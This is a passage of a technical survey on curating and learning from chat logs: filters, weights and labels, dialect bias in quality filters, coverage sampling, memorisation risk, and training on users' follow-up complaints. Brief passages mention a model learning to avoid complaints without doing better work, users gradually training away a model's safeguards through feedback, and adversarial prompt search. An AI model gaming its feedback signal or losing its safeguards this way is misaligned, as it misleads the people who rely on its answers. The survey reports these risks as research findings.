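*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared filters, weights and labels on the same data. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate aims: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code. For labelling, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence or line, then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker.

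The average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.0141 with plain imitation to 0.0011 with labels. Labels gave the best or joint-best trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and staying close to GPT-3's predictions, which the researchers used to measure general ability. Filtering also avoided unwanted text well and did best on Python style, but it reduced general ability the most on two of the three aims, probably because it discarded useful text along with the unwanted parts.

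Models trained with the two weighting methods, one of them Peng and colleagues', produced only slightly less unwanted text and lost a good deal of general ability. This may be because exponential weights never reach zero, so the model is still trained to produce bad sentences, only with less emphasis. But with a small enough $\beta$, weighting should behave much like filtering, which did well, so the poor results may partly reflect the settings tried.

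Labelling also had drawbacks. It made the generated text a little less varied, and on tests of whether generated programs worked, filtering and both weighting methods matched or beat it. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests that part of the apparent loss of ability came from measuring the models on GPT-3's text, which has no markers.

Labelling helped more when it started earlier in training. On personal information, where lower scores are better, a model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013. Models that trained by plain imitation first scored 0.0018 when the researchers used feedback for the second half of training and 0.0023 when they used it only for roughly the last tenth. These results favour labelling data before the main training run, but a company that only fine-tunes an existing model on its logs can't do that.

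### Labelling a robot's actions

$\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) is a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that uses labels for individual actions. A person marks each attempt at a task as a success or failure. A value network then learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that will fail. If an action improves the predicted outcome by more than a threshold set for the task, the training text includes "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". When the robot is working, the model always receives the positive label.

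This means an attempt doesn't have to be perfect, because even a failed one can contain many actions labelled positive. Slow actions tend to be labelled negative, since every extra step counts against them. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the researchers assume the corrections are good and label those actions positive without using the value network.

The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned it on demonstrations, let the robot practise, labelled the new attempts and trained the model again on all the data. At making espresso and folding varied laundry, the final model had more than twice as many successes per hour as the version before practice, and roughly half the failure rate. The earlier version already succeeded most of the time at folding T-shirts and shorts, so the main gain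 there was speed. A stricter test required a T-shirt to end up with its collar facing upwards, and after two rounds of 600 attempts each, the success rate reached 97%.

These gains come from practice and labels together. To compare labels with other methods, Amin and colleagues used the same practice data for T-shirts and shorts to train one model with Peng and colleagues' weights and another with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Both had far fewer successes per hour than the model trained with labels. The weighted model succeeded reasonably often but was slow. Amin and colleagues argue that weighting ignores too much of the data. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only one task, and the weighted model started from a version whose earlier training had not included labels, which may explain some of the difference.

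*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this approach also lets developers test each new version of the model on the robot before it collects more data, because the model changes only between batches of practice.

### Labels for larger language models

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested labels on models with 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. A 30-billion-parameter judge model scored each document on style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, then combined the scores into one of five labels from "low" to "high". The researchers put each document's label before its text and trained as usual.

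Labelling the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data, raised the average score of a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch from 43.1 to 48.7 over eight tests. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 35.8% to 50.2%, while accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 58.1% to 56.1%. In a related experiment, a labelled model performed about as well as an ordinary one when it received no label at use, so the gain depended on prompting with a high-quality label. The baseline model was trained on the same documents without labels, so the results don't show whether filtering out the low-scoring documents would have worked as well.

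Labels helped less in fine-tuning, the stage closest to training on chat logs. Average scores on three datasets rose from 36.5 to 37.7, from 49.2 to 50.0 and from 43.7 to 45.4. Cui and colleagues attribute the small gains to earlier curation, which had already made the data fairly uniform. Raw logs vary more, so labels might help more there, but the researchers didn't test any. Having the judge compare pairs of examples, which separates similar ones better, raised the third dataset's score from 45.4 to 46.1.

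The judge's standards also limited the results. Replacing the five labels with written critiques of a sentence or two raised the average score on a general mixture of data from 53.1 to 55.7, but lowered the score on a set of harder maths problems by 5.1 points. In another test, critiques improved one coding score and lowered another, perhaps because the judge was rating code by criteria meant for prose. Labels reduced the harm from unsuitable data but didn't eliminate it. A stronger model that had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens scored 92.1% on the school maths test. Extra training on a maths collection lowered that to 78.3% without labels and 87.5% with them.

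Automatic labels also need curation. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that follows written descriptions of playing style. A small model trained to write these descriptions from all of a larger model's output had the same 4.5% error rate as the larger model. It made fewer errors when the researchers trained it only on descriptions that the games did not contradict, and they then used it to relabel 4.75 million sets of descriptions. A developer can remove a bad label and keep the game it describes, whereas a filter removes the whole record.

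### Choosing between filters, weights and labels

| | Filter | Weights | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Records above the threshold | Every record, mostly the best | Every record |
| Needs | A reliable ranking | Scores with a meaningful scale, and a suitable $\beta$ | Reliable labels, and the right request at use |
| Main risk | Losing coverage | A few records dominating | Requests that the data can't support |

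A filter needs the least information because it uses only the order of the scores. Exponential weights also depend on the scale, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If a judge spread its scores widely on essays and narrowly on code, the weights would favour high-scoring essays over other essays more strongly than high-scoring code over other code, even if the judge ranked both equally well.

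Of the three methods, only labelling lets a user change the request after training. This is useful when people disagree about what is good, since one model could offer both brief and detailed answers. But labelling also leaves poor behaviour in the model, and a missing or wrong request can bring it out. Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would provoke unwanted text. Every method they tested, including labelling, became steadily worse over ten rounds, though labelling still produced much less toxic text and personal information than plain imitation.

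### Requests beyond the data

A model trained on labelled records can be asked for better results than any contributor achieved. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot by requesting returns above the highest in the data. A simple network that received the situation and the target together often matched the requested return up to about the best on record, then performed much worse as the target rose further. The drop was sharpest when most of the data came from poor attempts.

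Decision Transformer didn't show this drop. The researchers suspected that, because it receives the target as a separate input, it could ignore targets unlike those in its training data. When they merged the target with the description of the situation so that the model could no longer ignore it, performance also fell at high targets. The original design is safer, but this is because it responds to an impossible target much as it does to an ordinary high one.

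High returns inside the recorded range can also be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a task in which a moving point earned rewards in a small central area but was penalised in a larger ring around it. The recorded movements were mostly random, so attempts that reached the centre usually lost more in the ring than they gained. Hardly any attempts ended with a positive return, and models trained with return labels never learned to achieve one. When the researchers rewarded getting closer to the centre instead, the same methods worked well.

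Nguyen and colleagues combine labels with weights. They sample high-return attempts more often but keep the rest, so the model trains more on the levels users will request. For the simple network, they also raise the target on some of the best attempts above any return in the data, while still training the model to take the recorded actions. A request for a return that high then produces behaviour close to the best recorded. These changes improved average performance by 18% for the simple network and 8% for Decision Transformer.

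## Keeping rare subjects and minority users in the data

Filters, weights and labels all depend on a score, and some people's writing can score lower than other writing of equal quality. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring records to improve the model's answers may then remove most of those people's writing. The remaining subjects and styles are more typical. Developers can select for coverage as well as quality, but rare records include many errors and a lot of spam, and the genuine ones are easier to trace to a person.

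### How a small bias becomes a large gap

Suppose good texts are equally common in a majority dialect and a minority one, but the scorer gives the minority dialect half a standard deviation less for the same quality. If scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the top 10% of the majority's texts means a threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the majority's average. That is 1.78 above the minority's average, and the share of its texts that pass is

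$$1 - \Phi(1.28 + 0.5) \approx 3.7\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $z$. If the minority dialect made up 5% of the original log, stricter filters would have these effects:

| Majority texts kept | Minority texts kept | Minority share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 1.2% |

The gap widens as the filter gets stricter, even though the bias stays the same. The few minority texts that pass are also better, on average, than the majority texts that pass, because they had to be better to get through. A developer could check for this difference by having people grade a sample of the texts the filter kept.

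The obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each group. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual collection of web text, uses some fixed limits for every language but tunes others, such as average word length, which varies between languages. Setting separate thresholds requires knowing which group each text belongs to. It also means assuming that good texts are equally common in every group, which is a bad assumption if most of the log's text in some language is machine-translated spam.

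### What audits of filters found

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 scored web pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small. Where home values were twice as high, a school's average score was one percentage point higher, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

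The scores also had little to do with how people usually judge quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Opinion pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about five points lower, so this scoring would be a poor way to filter chat logs, where those words are common.

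In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. One filter scored pages by their similarity to those linked from Reddit. Its top 10% of all pages included 43% of those by game developers, and its bottom 10% included 31% of those by home inspectors. A language detector was 2.4 times as likely to discard a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed English with another language. Contrary to expectations, nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even on the same topic, and a country's scores had no significant relationship with its GDP.

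Later audits looked at particular groups. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on web texts that a classifier had labelled as African American Language or White Mainstream English, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. This result depends on the classifier, which was often wrong in a check on C4, a widely used web collection. Readers found features of African American Language in fewer than a third of the texts it had most confidently labelled that way. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter probably should remove.

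By the same study's document counts, C4's block list, which removes any page containing a listed word, removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language and about 8% of all documents. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four harm filters had flagged. Among these, a list of sexual terms used for C4 flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the sample includes only flagged sentences, these rates overstate how often the list flags ordinary text. A list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people slightly more often than those mentioning transgender people.

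Comparing different people's texts can't fully separate style from content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, avoided this problem by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from a popular "educational value" classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and 6–7% of the pages that originally scored below its usual threshold now passed. Some rewrites may have been clearer, but this is good evidence that the classifier rewards style as well as content.

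Model judges have biases too, though not always against the smaller group. Mire, Aysola and colleagues' *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on African American Language and frequently scored it lower. Yang's *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that the penalty depended on the task and the model, and that isolated words from the dialect scored higher. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) found that models marked down non-native writing even when they weren't told who wrote it, much as native speakers did.

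The evidence conflicts on which languages judges favour. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to languages with little training data. But in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges' scores for identical content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom. In the worked example, a bias of half a standard deviation in the minority's favour would let 22% of its texts through. A developer therefore has to measure its particular judge's bias, ideally with matched texts, before correcting for it.

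### Selecting for coverage

A developer can protect rare subjects by grouping records by content and deciding how many to take from each group. The developer converts each record into a list of numbers that represents its content, then clusters records whose numbers are close. Suppose a log has 9,000 records about coding, 900 about cooking and 100 about crop disease, and the developer wants to keep 300. A proportional sample takes 270, 27 and 3. An equal sample takes 100 from each, which includes every crop-disease record regardless of quality. Quotas proportional to the square root of each cluster's size give 211, 67 and 22. Any of these schemes can go wrong if a cluster consists of spam, which then gets its own quota, or if the clusters reflect formatting more than subject.

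Removing near-duplicates also stops common templates from crowding out rare records. A standard method counts the three-word sequences that two texts share and divides by the number that appear in either. If two 20-word questions differ only in one word near the middle, they share 15 of 21 sequences, or 71%. With a threshold of 70%, the developer would delete one of them, which is fine for a pasted template but not if one question asks about the adult dose and the other about the child dose.

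Inverse-frequency weighting keeps every record and gives each a weight of $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of records in its group, so every group has the same total weight. Suppose a log of 10,000 records has 100 common subjects with 99 records each and 100 records that each form their own group. If 40 of those 100 are garbled, they make up 0.4% of the log but get 20% of the total weight. Capping a rare record's weight at ten times that of a common one reduces this share to 3.7%. Quality checks therefore matter most for the records whose weights the developer plans to raise.

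Importance resampling is useful when the developer knows what mix of data the model should learn from. It draws each record with probability proportional to

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{log}}(x)},$$

the record's estimated frequency in the target data divided by its frequency in the log. If the log is 90% English and 10% Spanish and the target is 60% and 40%, English records get a weight of 0.67 and Spanish ones a weight of 4. The effective sample size falls to half the log. The method can't supply missing material, either. *The Culture Funnel* (2026), for example, found that a fine-tuning collection with fairly varied locations still lacked content about South America.

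Real targets are more complicated than two languages, so developers estimate how well each text matches the target from its words or from a model's representation of it. A poor estimate can make coverage worse. *DAiSy* (2026) tested a method that is related to importance resampling but simpler: it picks the texts most similar to a target. The method took 48% of its tokens from Portuguese, even though the stream it selected from was balanced between languages. The resulting model improved steadily in Portuguese and got much worse in the other languages.

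Limiting how much data each user contributes stops a few people from dominating the log. A limit of ten sessions each would remove at least 65% of the sessions from the long-term WildChat users in Zhu and colleagues' study. But IP addresses don't reliably identify users, since a whole school may share one and a spammer can use hundreds. The limit can also remove rare content, for example if most of the log's Yoruba comes from three heavy users.

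### Correcting for what users were shown

These methods work with whatever the log contains, but the log also depends on what the system chose to show. Recommender systems have the same problem, since people can't click on a film that never appears on their screen. The usual correction, inverse-propensity weighting, divides each observation by its probability of being shown:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{o_i\,r_i}{p_i}.$$

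Here $N$ is the number of users, $o_i$ is 1 if user $i$ saw the item and 0 otherwise, $r_i$ is the user's reaction and $p_i$ is the probability that the system would show the item to that user. Because $o_i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$, each term averages to $r_i$, so the estimate is right on average.

Suppose a code editor shows each of its 1,000 users either a common type of suggestion, with probability 90%, or a rare type, with probability 10%. About 900 users see the common type and 450 accept it, while about 100 see the rare type and 70 accept it. A model trained to imitate accepted suggestions would get more than six times as many examples of the common type. Dividing the number of acceptances for each type by the probability of showing it gives $450/0.9 = 500$ for the common type and $70/0.1 = 700$ for the rare type, so more users would have accepted the rare type if everyone had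 seen both.

The correction is noisy for rarely shown items. In this example, the estimated acceptance rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points for the common type and 8 for the rare one. If the editor showed the rare type to only one user in 1,000, a single acceptance would count as 1,000. The estimate would be 0% about half the time and at least 100% the rest of the time. Limiting the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. With a maximum weight of 5, the rare type's 70 acceptances would count as 350, and the rare type would again appear less popular than the common one.

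Nothing can correct for items that the system never shows. A chatbot that always gives its most likely answer produces no evidence about the alternatives, so a developer who wants to use this method has to show some less likely answers and record their probabilities. The method also doesn't fix missing ratings unless the developer knows how likely each user was to leave a rating.

### Combining quality and diversity

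Developers can trade quality against novelty one record at a time. *M-DaQ* (2025), a method for multilingual instruction data, adapts a rule from search engines, which in its usual form picks the record with the highest value of

$$\lambda\, q(x) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\,\text{sim}(x,s),$$

where $q$ is quality, $S$ is the set already selected, sim measures similarity and $\lambda$ sets the balance. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a record with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to one already chosen gets −0.025, while a record with a quality of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.2 and goes in first. M-DaQ also trains its own quality scorer, because general-purpose judges are inconsistent between languages.

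Cui and colleagues measured the quality and range of content in their selections of 50,000 instruction examples. Random selection covered a fairly broad range but had lower average quality, while a competing method had higher quality but a narrower range. Their own method, which had also produced the best models, scored highest on both. *QuaDMix* (2025) found that choosing pretraining data for quality and diversity together gave better results than the methods it was compared with.

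Training on a more diverse set of examples can work better than training on a higher-scoring one. The clearest case is in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, where random examples beat a top-scoring set made up entirely of maths problems. *FineVision* (2025) found that removing examples with low quality scores from its image and text data generally didn't improve models. This is weaker evidence for diversity, because the unfiltered data was larger as well as more varied, and the scores may have been poor measures of quality.

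Some evidence favours strict filtering. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), models trained repeatedly on a small, high-quality set of German text consistently outperformed models trained once on a larger, less filtered set. Strict filtering may do little harm when the selected texts still cover what the tests measure, but ordinary tests can miss losses elsewhere. FineVision cites a study in which keeping only English image captions raised scores on Western-centred tests but made the model worse for poorer and less represented groups.

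### The privacy cost of rare records

Keeping a rare record has a cost for the person who wrote it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a model has memorised example $i$ as

$$P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i).$$

If a model gets an example right 95% of the time when trained on it and 5% of the time when trained without it, the example's score is 0.9. Common examples score low because the model can learn the same answer from similar ones.

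Feldman argues that a model often has to memorise rare examples to be accurate. Suppose a training set of $n$ examples contains only one from some group. The group may make up about $1/n$ of all data, in which case it will appear again and the model should learn the answer, or it may be so rare that learning the answer is useless. One example can't show which is true, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both kinds, and sometimes mislabelled examples too. In a calculation with 50,000 examples and a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the examples were the only one of their kind, and a model that didn't fit them had an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. The theory concerns classification and assumes that the model can't infer the rare answers from other examples, so it applies more to isolated facts than to, say, grammar.

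Recent measurements support the link between rarity and exposure. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that the smallest groups were the most vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on invented job applications, a few of which asked for a random number that the model could only memorise. The models memorised such examples more strongly when they were rare among easy ones. Developers often stop training when the average error on new data stops falling, but this did least to limit memorisation of rare, unpredictable details, and personal information tends to consist of such details.

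The average record in a very large dataset is much safer. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a membership attack on a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 96 out of 100 when the model was trained on 19 million short texts, but only 55 when it was trained on 171 million. Guessing scores 50. This is reassuring for pretraining, but fine-tuning sets are usually far smaller, and averages can hide the people most at risk. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical-imaging models in which an attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly, many from under-represented groups.

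Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, reduces this risk but lowers accuracy, and Feldman's theory implies that rare groups lose the most. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that it removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Their alternative trains the main model on one half of the data and a second model on the other half, then penalises the main model wherever it is much more confident than the second. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. But the penalty applies to anything that only one half of the data supports, which could include a rare fact worth learning as well as someone's phone number.

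Giving a rare record more weight probably increases the risk that the model memorises it, because the effect is similar to training on that record many times. Weighting individual words may have a different effect. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gave more weight to words that are distinctive of a document, and in one full fine-tuning test this shortened the passages the model copied by 58% on average. A safer way to cover a rare subject is to recruit more people who agree to contribute records about it, because the model can then learn from what the records share and relies less on memorising any one of them.

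## Learning from users' reactions instead of copying logged answers

Filters, weights, labels and coverage quotas all change which logged answers a model copies, or how strongly it copies them. A developer can instead train the model on what users said next. The log then doesn't need to contain good answers, because a complaint about a bad one is useful too. This is the best case for using raw logs, because most of the harm may come from copying answers rather than from the logs themselves. The evidence partly supports this. In one experiment, copying logged answers made a model much worse, while learning from users' follow-ups to the same answers mostly made it better. But these methods have generally worked better on selected conversations, and a model trained on reactions can learn to avoid complaints without doing better work.

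Follow-up messages with feedback are fairly common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 27% tried again with some feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Another 5% repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1% were positive. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages tried again with feedback. Such messages are hard to detect automatically, however. Liu and colleagues marked the feedback in whole conversations by hand, and GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of it. Of the messages the model flagged, 39% were not feedback.

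### Re-scoring an answer in hindsight

A model can often fix an answer after reading the user's complaint. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use a form of self-distillation to train the model to make its first answer more like the one it would give after reading the complaint.

Each exchange in the log consists of the conversation so far, $x$, the recorded answer, $y$, and the user's follow-up, $o$. The developer runs the model on $x$ and notes the probability $p_i$ that it gives to each token $i$ of the recorded answer, given the tokens before it. The developer then adds $o$ to the prompt, with an instruction to use this future message as guidance, and notes the new probabilities, $q_i$. The training signal for each token is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

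$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i.$$

Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The method doesn't need a new answer, a reward model or a rating.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model initially gave "YES" a probability of 70% and a comma after it 60%. With the objection in its context, it might give "YES" 75% and the comma 5%. The signal is then about +0.07 for "YES" and −2.5 for the comma, so training hardly changes the answer but makes the model much less likely to continue after it. The later words may get signals close to zero, because some explanation has to follow once the comma is there.

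Imitation training would have made all of these tokens more likely, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against them all, including the correct "YES".

Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked at the signals for other follow-ups. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative values. When the user changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, all the values were close to zero. If this holds in general, irrelevant follow-ups do little harm, so developers have less need to filter them out.

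The paper also argues that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the user's satisfaction. One assumption is that the model updates on a follow-up by Bayes' rule, which means multiplying each answer's probability by the chance that the answer would draw that follow-up, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

This can't explain the water example. The objection is far more likely after "YES, water is wet" than after a bare "YES", so by Bayes' rule it would be evidence for the longer answer. The method gets the opposite result because the model treats the follow-up as an instruction. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theory does.

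### Copying and re-scoring on the same conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a subset of WildChat rich in feedback. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had built this subset, *WildFeedback*, by having GPT-4o look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in users' follow-ups. The training set had 14,000 of these conversations, with about 50,000 exchanges. For comparison, Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained one model to imitate the answers in WildFeedback, and another by re-scoring on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

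AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, adjusted for answer length. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify. The other columns show win rates on hard prompts (mostly coding and maths) and on creative writing, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
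|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Copying, feedback-rich | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 51.2 |
| Re-scoring, feedback-rich | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Re-scoring, feedback-rich | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Re-scoring, random | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

Training Qwen3-4B to copy logged answers halved its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 and lowered its other four scores. Re-scoring the same answers raised its AlpacaEval 2.0 score by 8.2 points but lowered its score on hard prompts by 1.2 points. Two versions of Olmo3-7B, another open model, mostly improved by less than two points on each test.

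These results are strong evidence that a log can be a useful source of corrections even when it is a bad source of answers. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of averaging. Imitation training does reproduce the mixture of contributors, but here GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, and Qwen3-4B was already better than GPT-3.5 on many of these tests. Copying a weaker model would be harmful even if its answers had no variety. By contrast, Llama-2 7B gained from copying WildChat because it started as a base model that hadn't yet learned to act as an assistant.

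The choice of conversations also made copying look worse. Users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the WildFeedback conversations, so the model was copying many answers that they had complained about. Copying random WildChat answers would have been a fairer test of imitation.

The result on random conversations matters most for the argument about raw data. Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.6 on IFEval, and lost 0.6 on hard prompts. AlpacaEval has only 805 questions, so chance could account for a change of that size. Learning from raw follow-ups at least seems safe, unlike copying logged answers. But the feedback-rich conversations gave nearly twice the gain on both tests and improved the score on hard prompts. WildFeedback keeps only about 3% of WildChat, so the better result came from heavy curation, even though nobody selected for good answers.

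The method has another limit when the answers come from an old log. In principle, it should re-score answers that the current model has just written, since those contain the mistakes the model is likely to make. When Qwen is trained on GPT-3.5's answers, part of the training corrects mistakes that Qwen might never make. Kleine Buening and colleagues accept the use of logged answers as an approximation.

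They tested the intended setting with simulated users. One user wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners and commented on every summary accordingly. After 50 exchanges, a judge playing the same user preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the user's preferences switched to their opposites after 250 exchanges, the model quickly adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

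Adapting a model to one person could protect unusual preferences, because the model doesn't have to match what most people like. But real users comment much less reliably than these simulated ones. The method also doesn't distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to make the model misbehave, so a persistent user could gradually train away the model's safeguards.

### Complaints as negative examples

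A simpler way to use complaints is to train a model away from the answers that caused them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, pair each disliked answer from WildFeedback, $y^-$, with a new answer from the model they are training, $y^+$. They then apply direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

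Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new answer becomes more likely relative to the disliked one, compared with the frozen copy. After each round, the improved model generates new answers for the next round.

They compared this with SPIN, an older method that does the reverse, using logged answers that satisfied users as the preferred examples and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. Both methods started from the same brief training on 491 conversations in which a revised answer had satisfied a previously dissatisfied user. The table gives scores on WildBench, the set of harder real requests, after two rounds with about 4,000 examples.

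| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| Towards liked answers (SPIN) | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Away from disliked answers (DRIFT) | 51.1 | 57.6 |

Even answers that users had liked were bad training targets. This is consistent with copying being the main problem, but these answers also came from older ChatGPT models, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one with Qwen3-4B.

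It is also unclear how much DRIFT's gains depend on users' reactions. Wang and colleagues repeated the training without them on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers from several models. The scores rose to 50.3 and 59.3, about as much as before. Training a model away from mediocre older answers may help regardless of who identifies them. A good test would be to train the model away from logged answers that nobody had complained about.

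One clear advantage of DRIFT's rejected answers is that they stay fixed. If both answers in a pair come from the current model, they grow more alike as it improves, leaving less difference for it to learn from. DRIFT's 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 52.5 in the fourth of five rounds and slipped to 51.2 in the fifth, while the compared methods peaked in the first round and then declined. DRIFT also preserved more variety. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each of 50 prompts and mapped them by meaning, and DRIFT's answers covered more of the high-scoring area than those of either of the other methods.

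### What users' words add

Users who complain about an answer often say what they wanted, and several teams have used this to write better answers. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the preference behind each complaint in WildFeedback and write a new answer that followed it. Training on pairs of new and old answers raised the small model Phi 3's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 24.3 to 34.9. But training it on GPT-4o's answers to ordinary UltraFeedback prompts raised the score to 32.5, so most of the gain came from having GPT-4o write the answers.

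Liu and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They took prompts whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once from scratch and once given the original answer and the complaint. Then they trained Vicuna-7B to imitate one set of answers or the other. Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, which rewrote its own answers. They tested the result on standard benchmarks and on conversations from 100 WildChat users, where OpenAI's o3 judged which answer each user would have preferred.

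| Model, source of new answers | Test | Without users' feedback | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3, GPT-4o | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 2, GPT-4o | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 2, its own | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| Vicuna-7B, GPT-4o-mini | MT-bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Vicuna-7B, GPT-4o-mini | WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
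| Llama 3.1 8B, its own | Simulated WildChat users | 46.3 | 52.0 |

The first three rows also differ in their prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback. In the other four rows, feedback helped most on MT-bench's short questions and when the judge evaluated answers for a particular user. It hurt performance on WildBench, whose requests are long and mostly well specified. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess what users left unsaid may make it follow precise instructions less closely.

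In an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a user asks for a pasta recipe and, after getting one, says that it should be vegan. A model trained to give the vegan recipe in reply to the first message learns to guess a detail that most people asking for pasta don't want. Don-Yehiya et al. had a model check whether complaints in real logs should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it judged that only 48% should.

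Liu and colleagues also found that complaints did not reliably identify which prompts are worth training on. When the answers were written from scratch, models trained on prompts that had drawn complaints always scored slightly lower on WildBench than models trained on random prompts. On MT-bench, Vicuna scored higher with the complaint prompts than with random ones, while Mistral scored lower.

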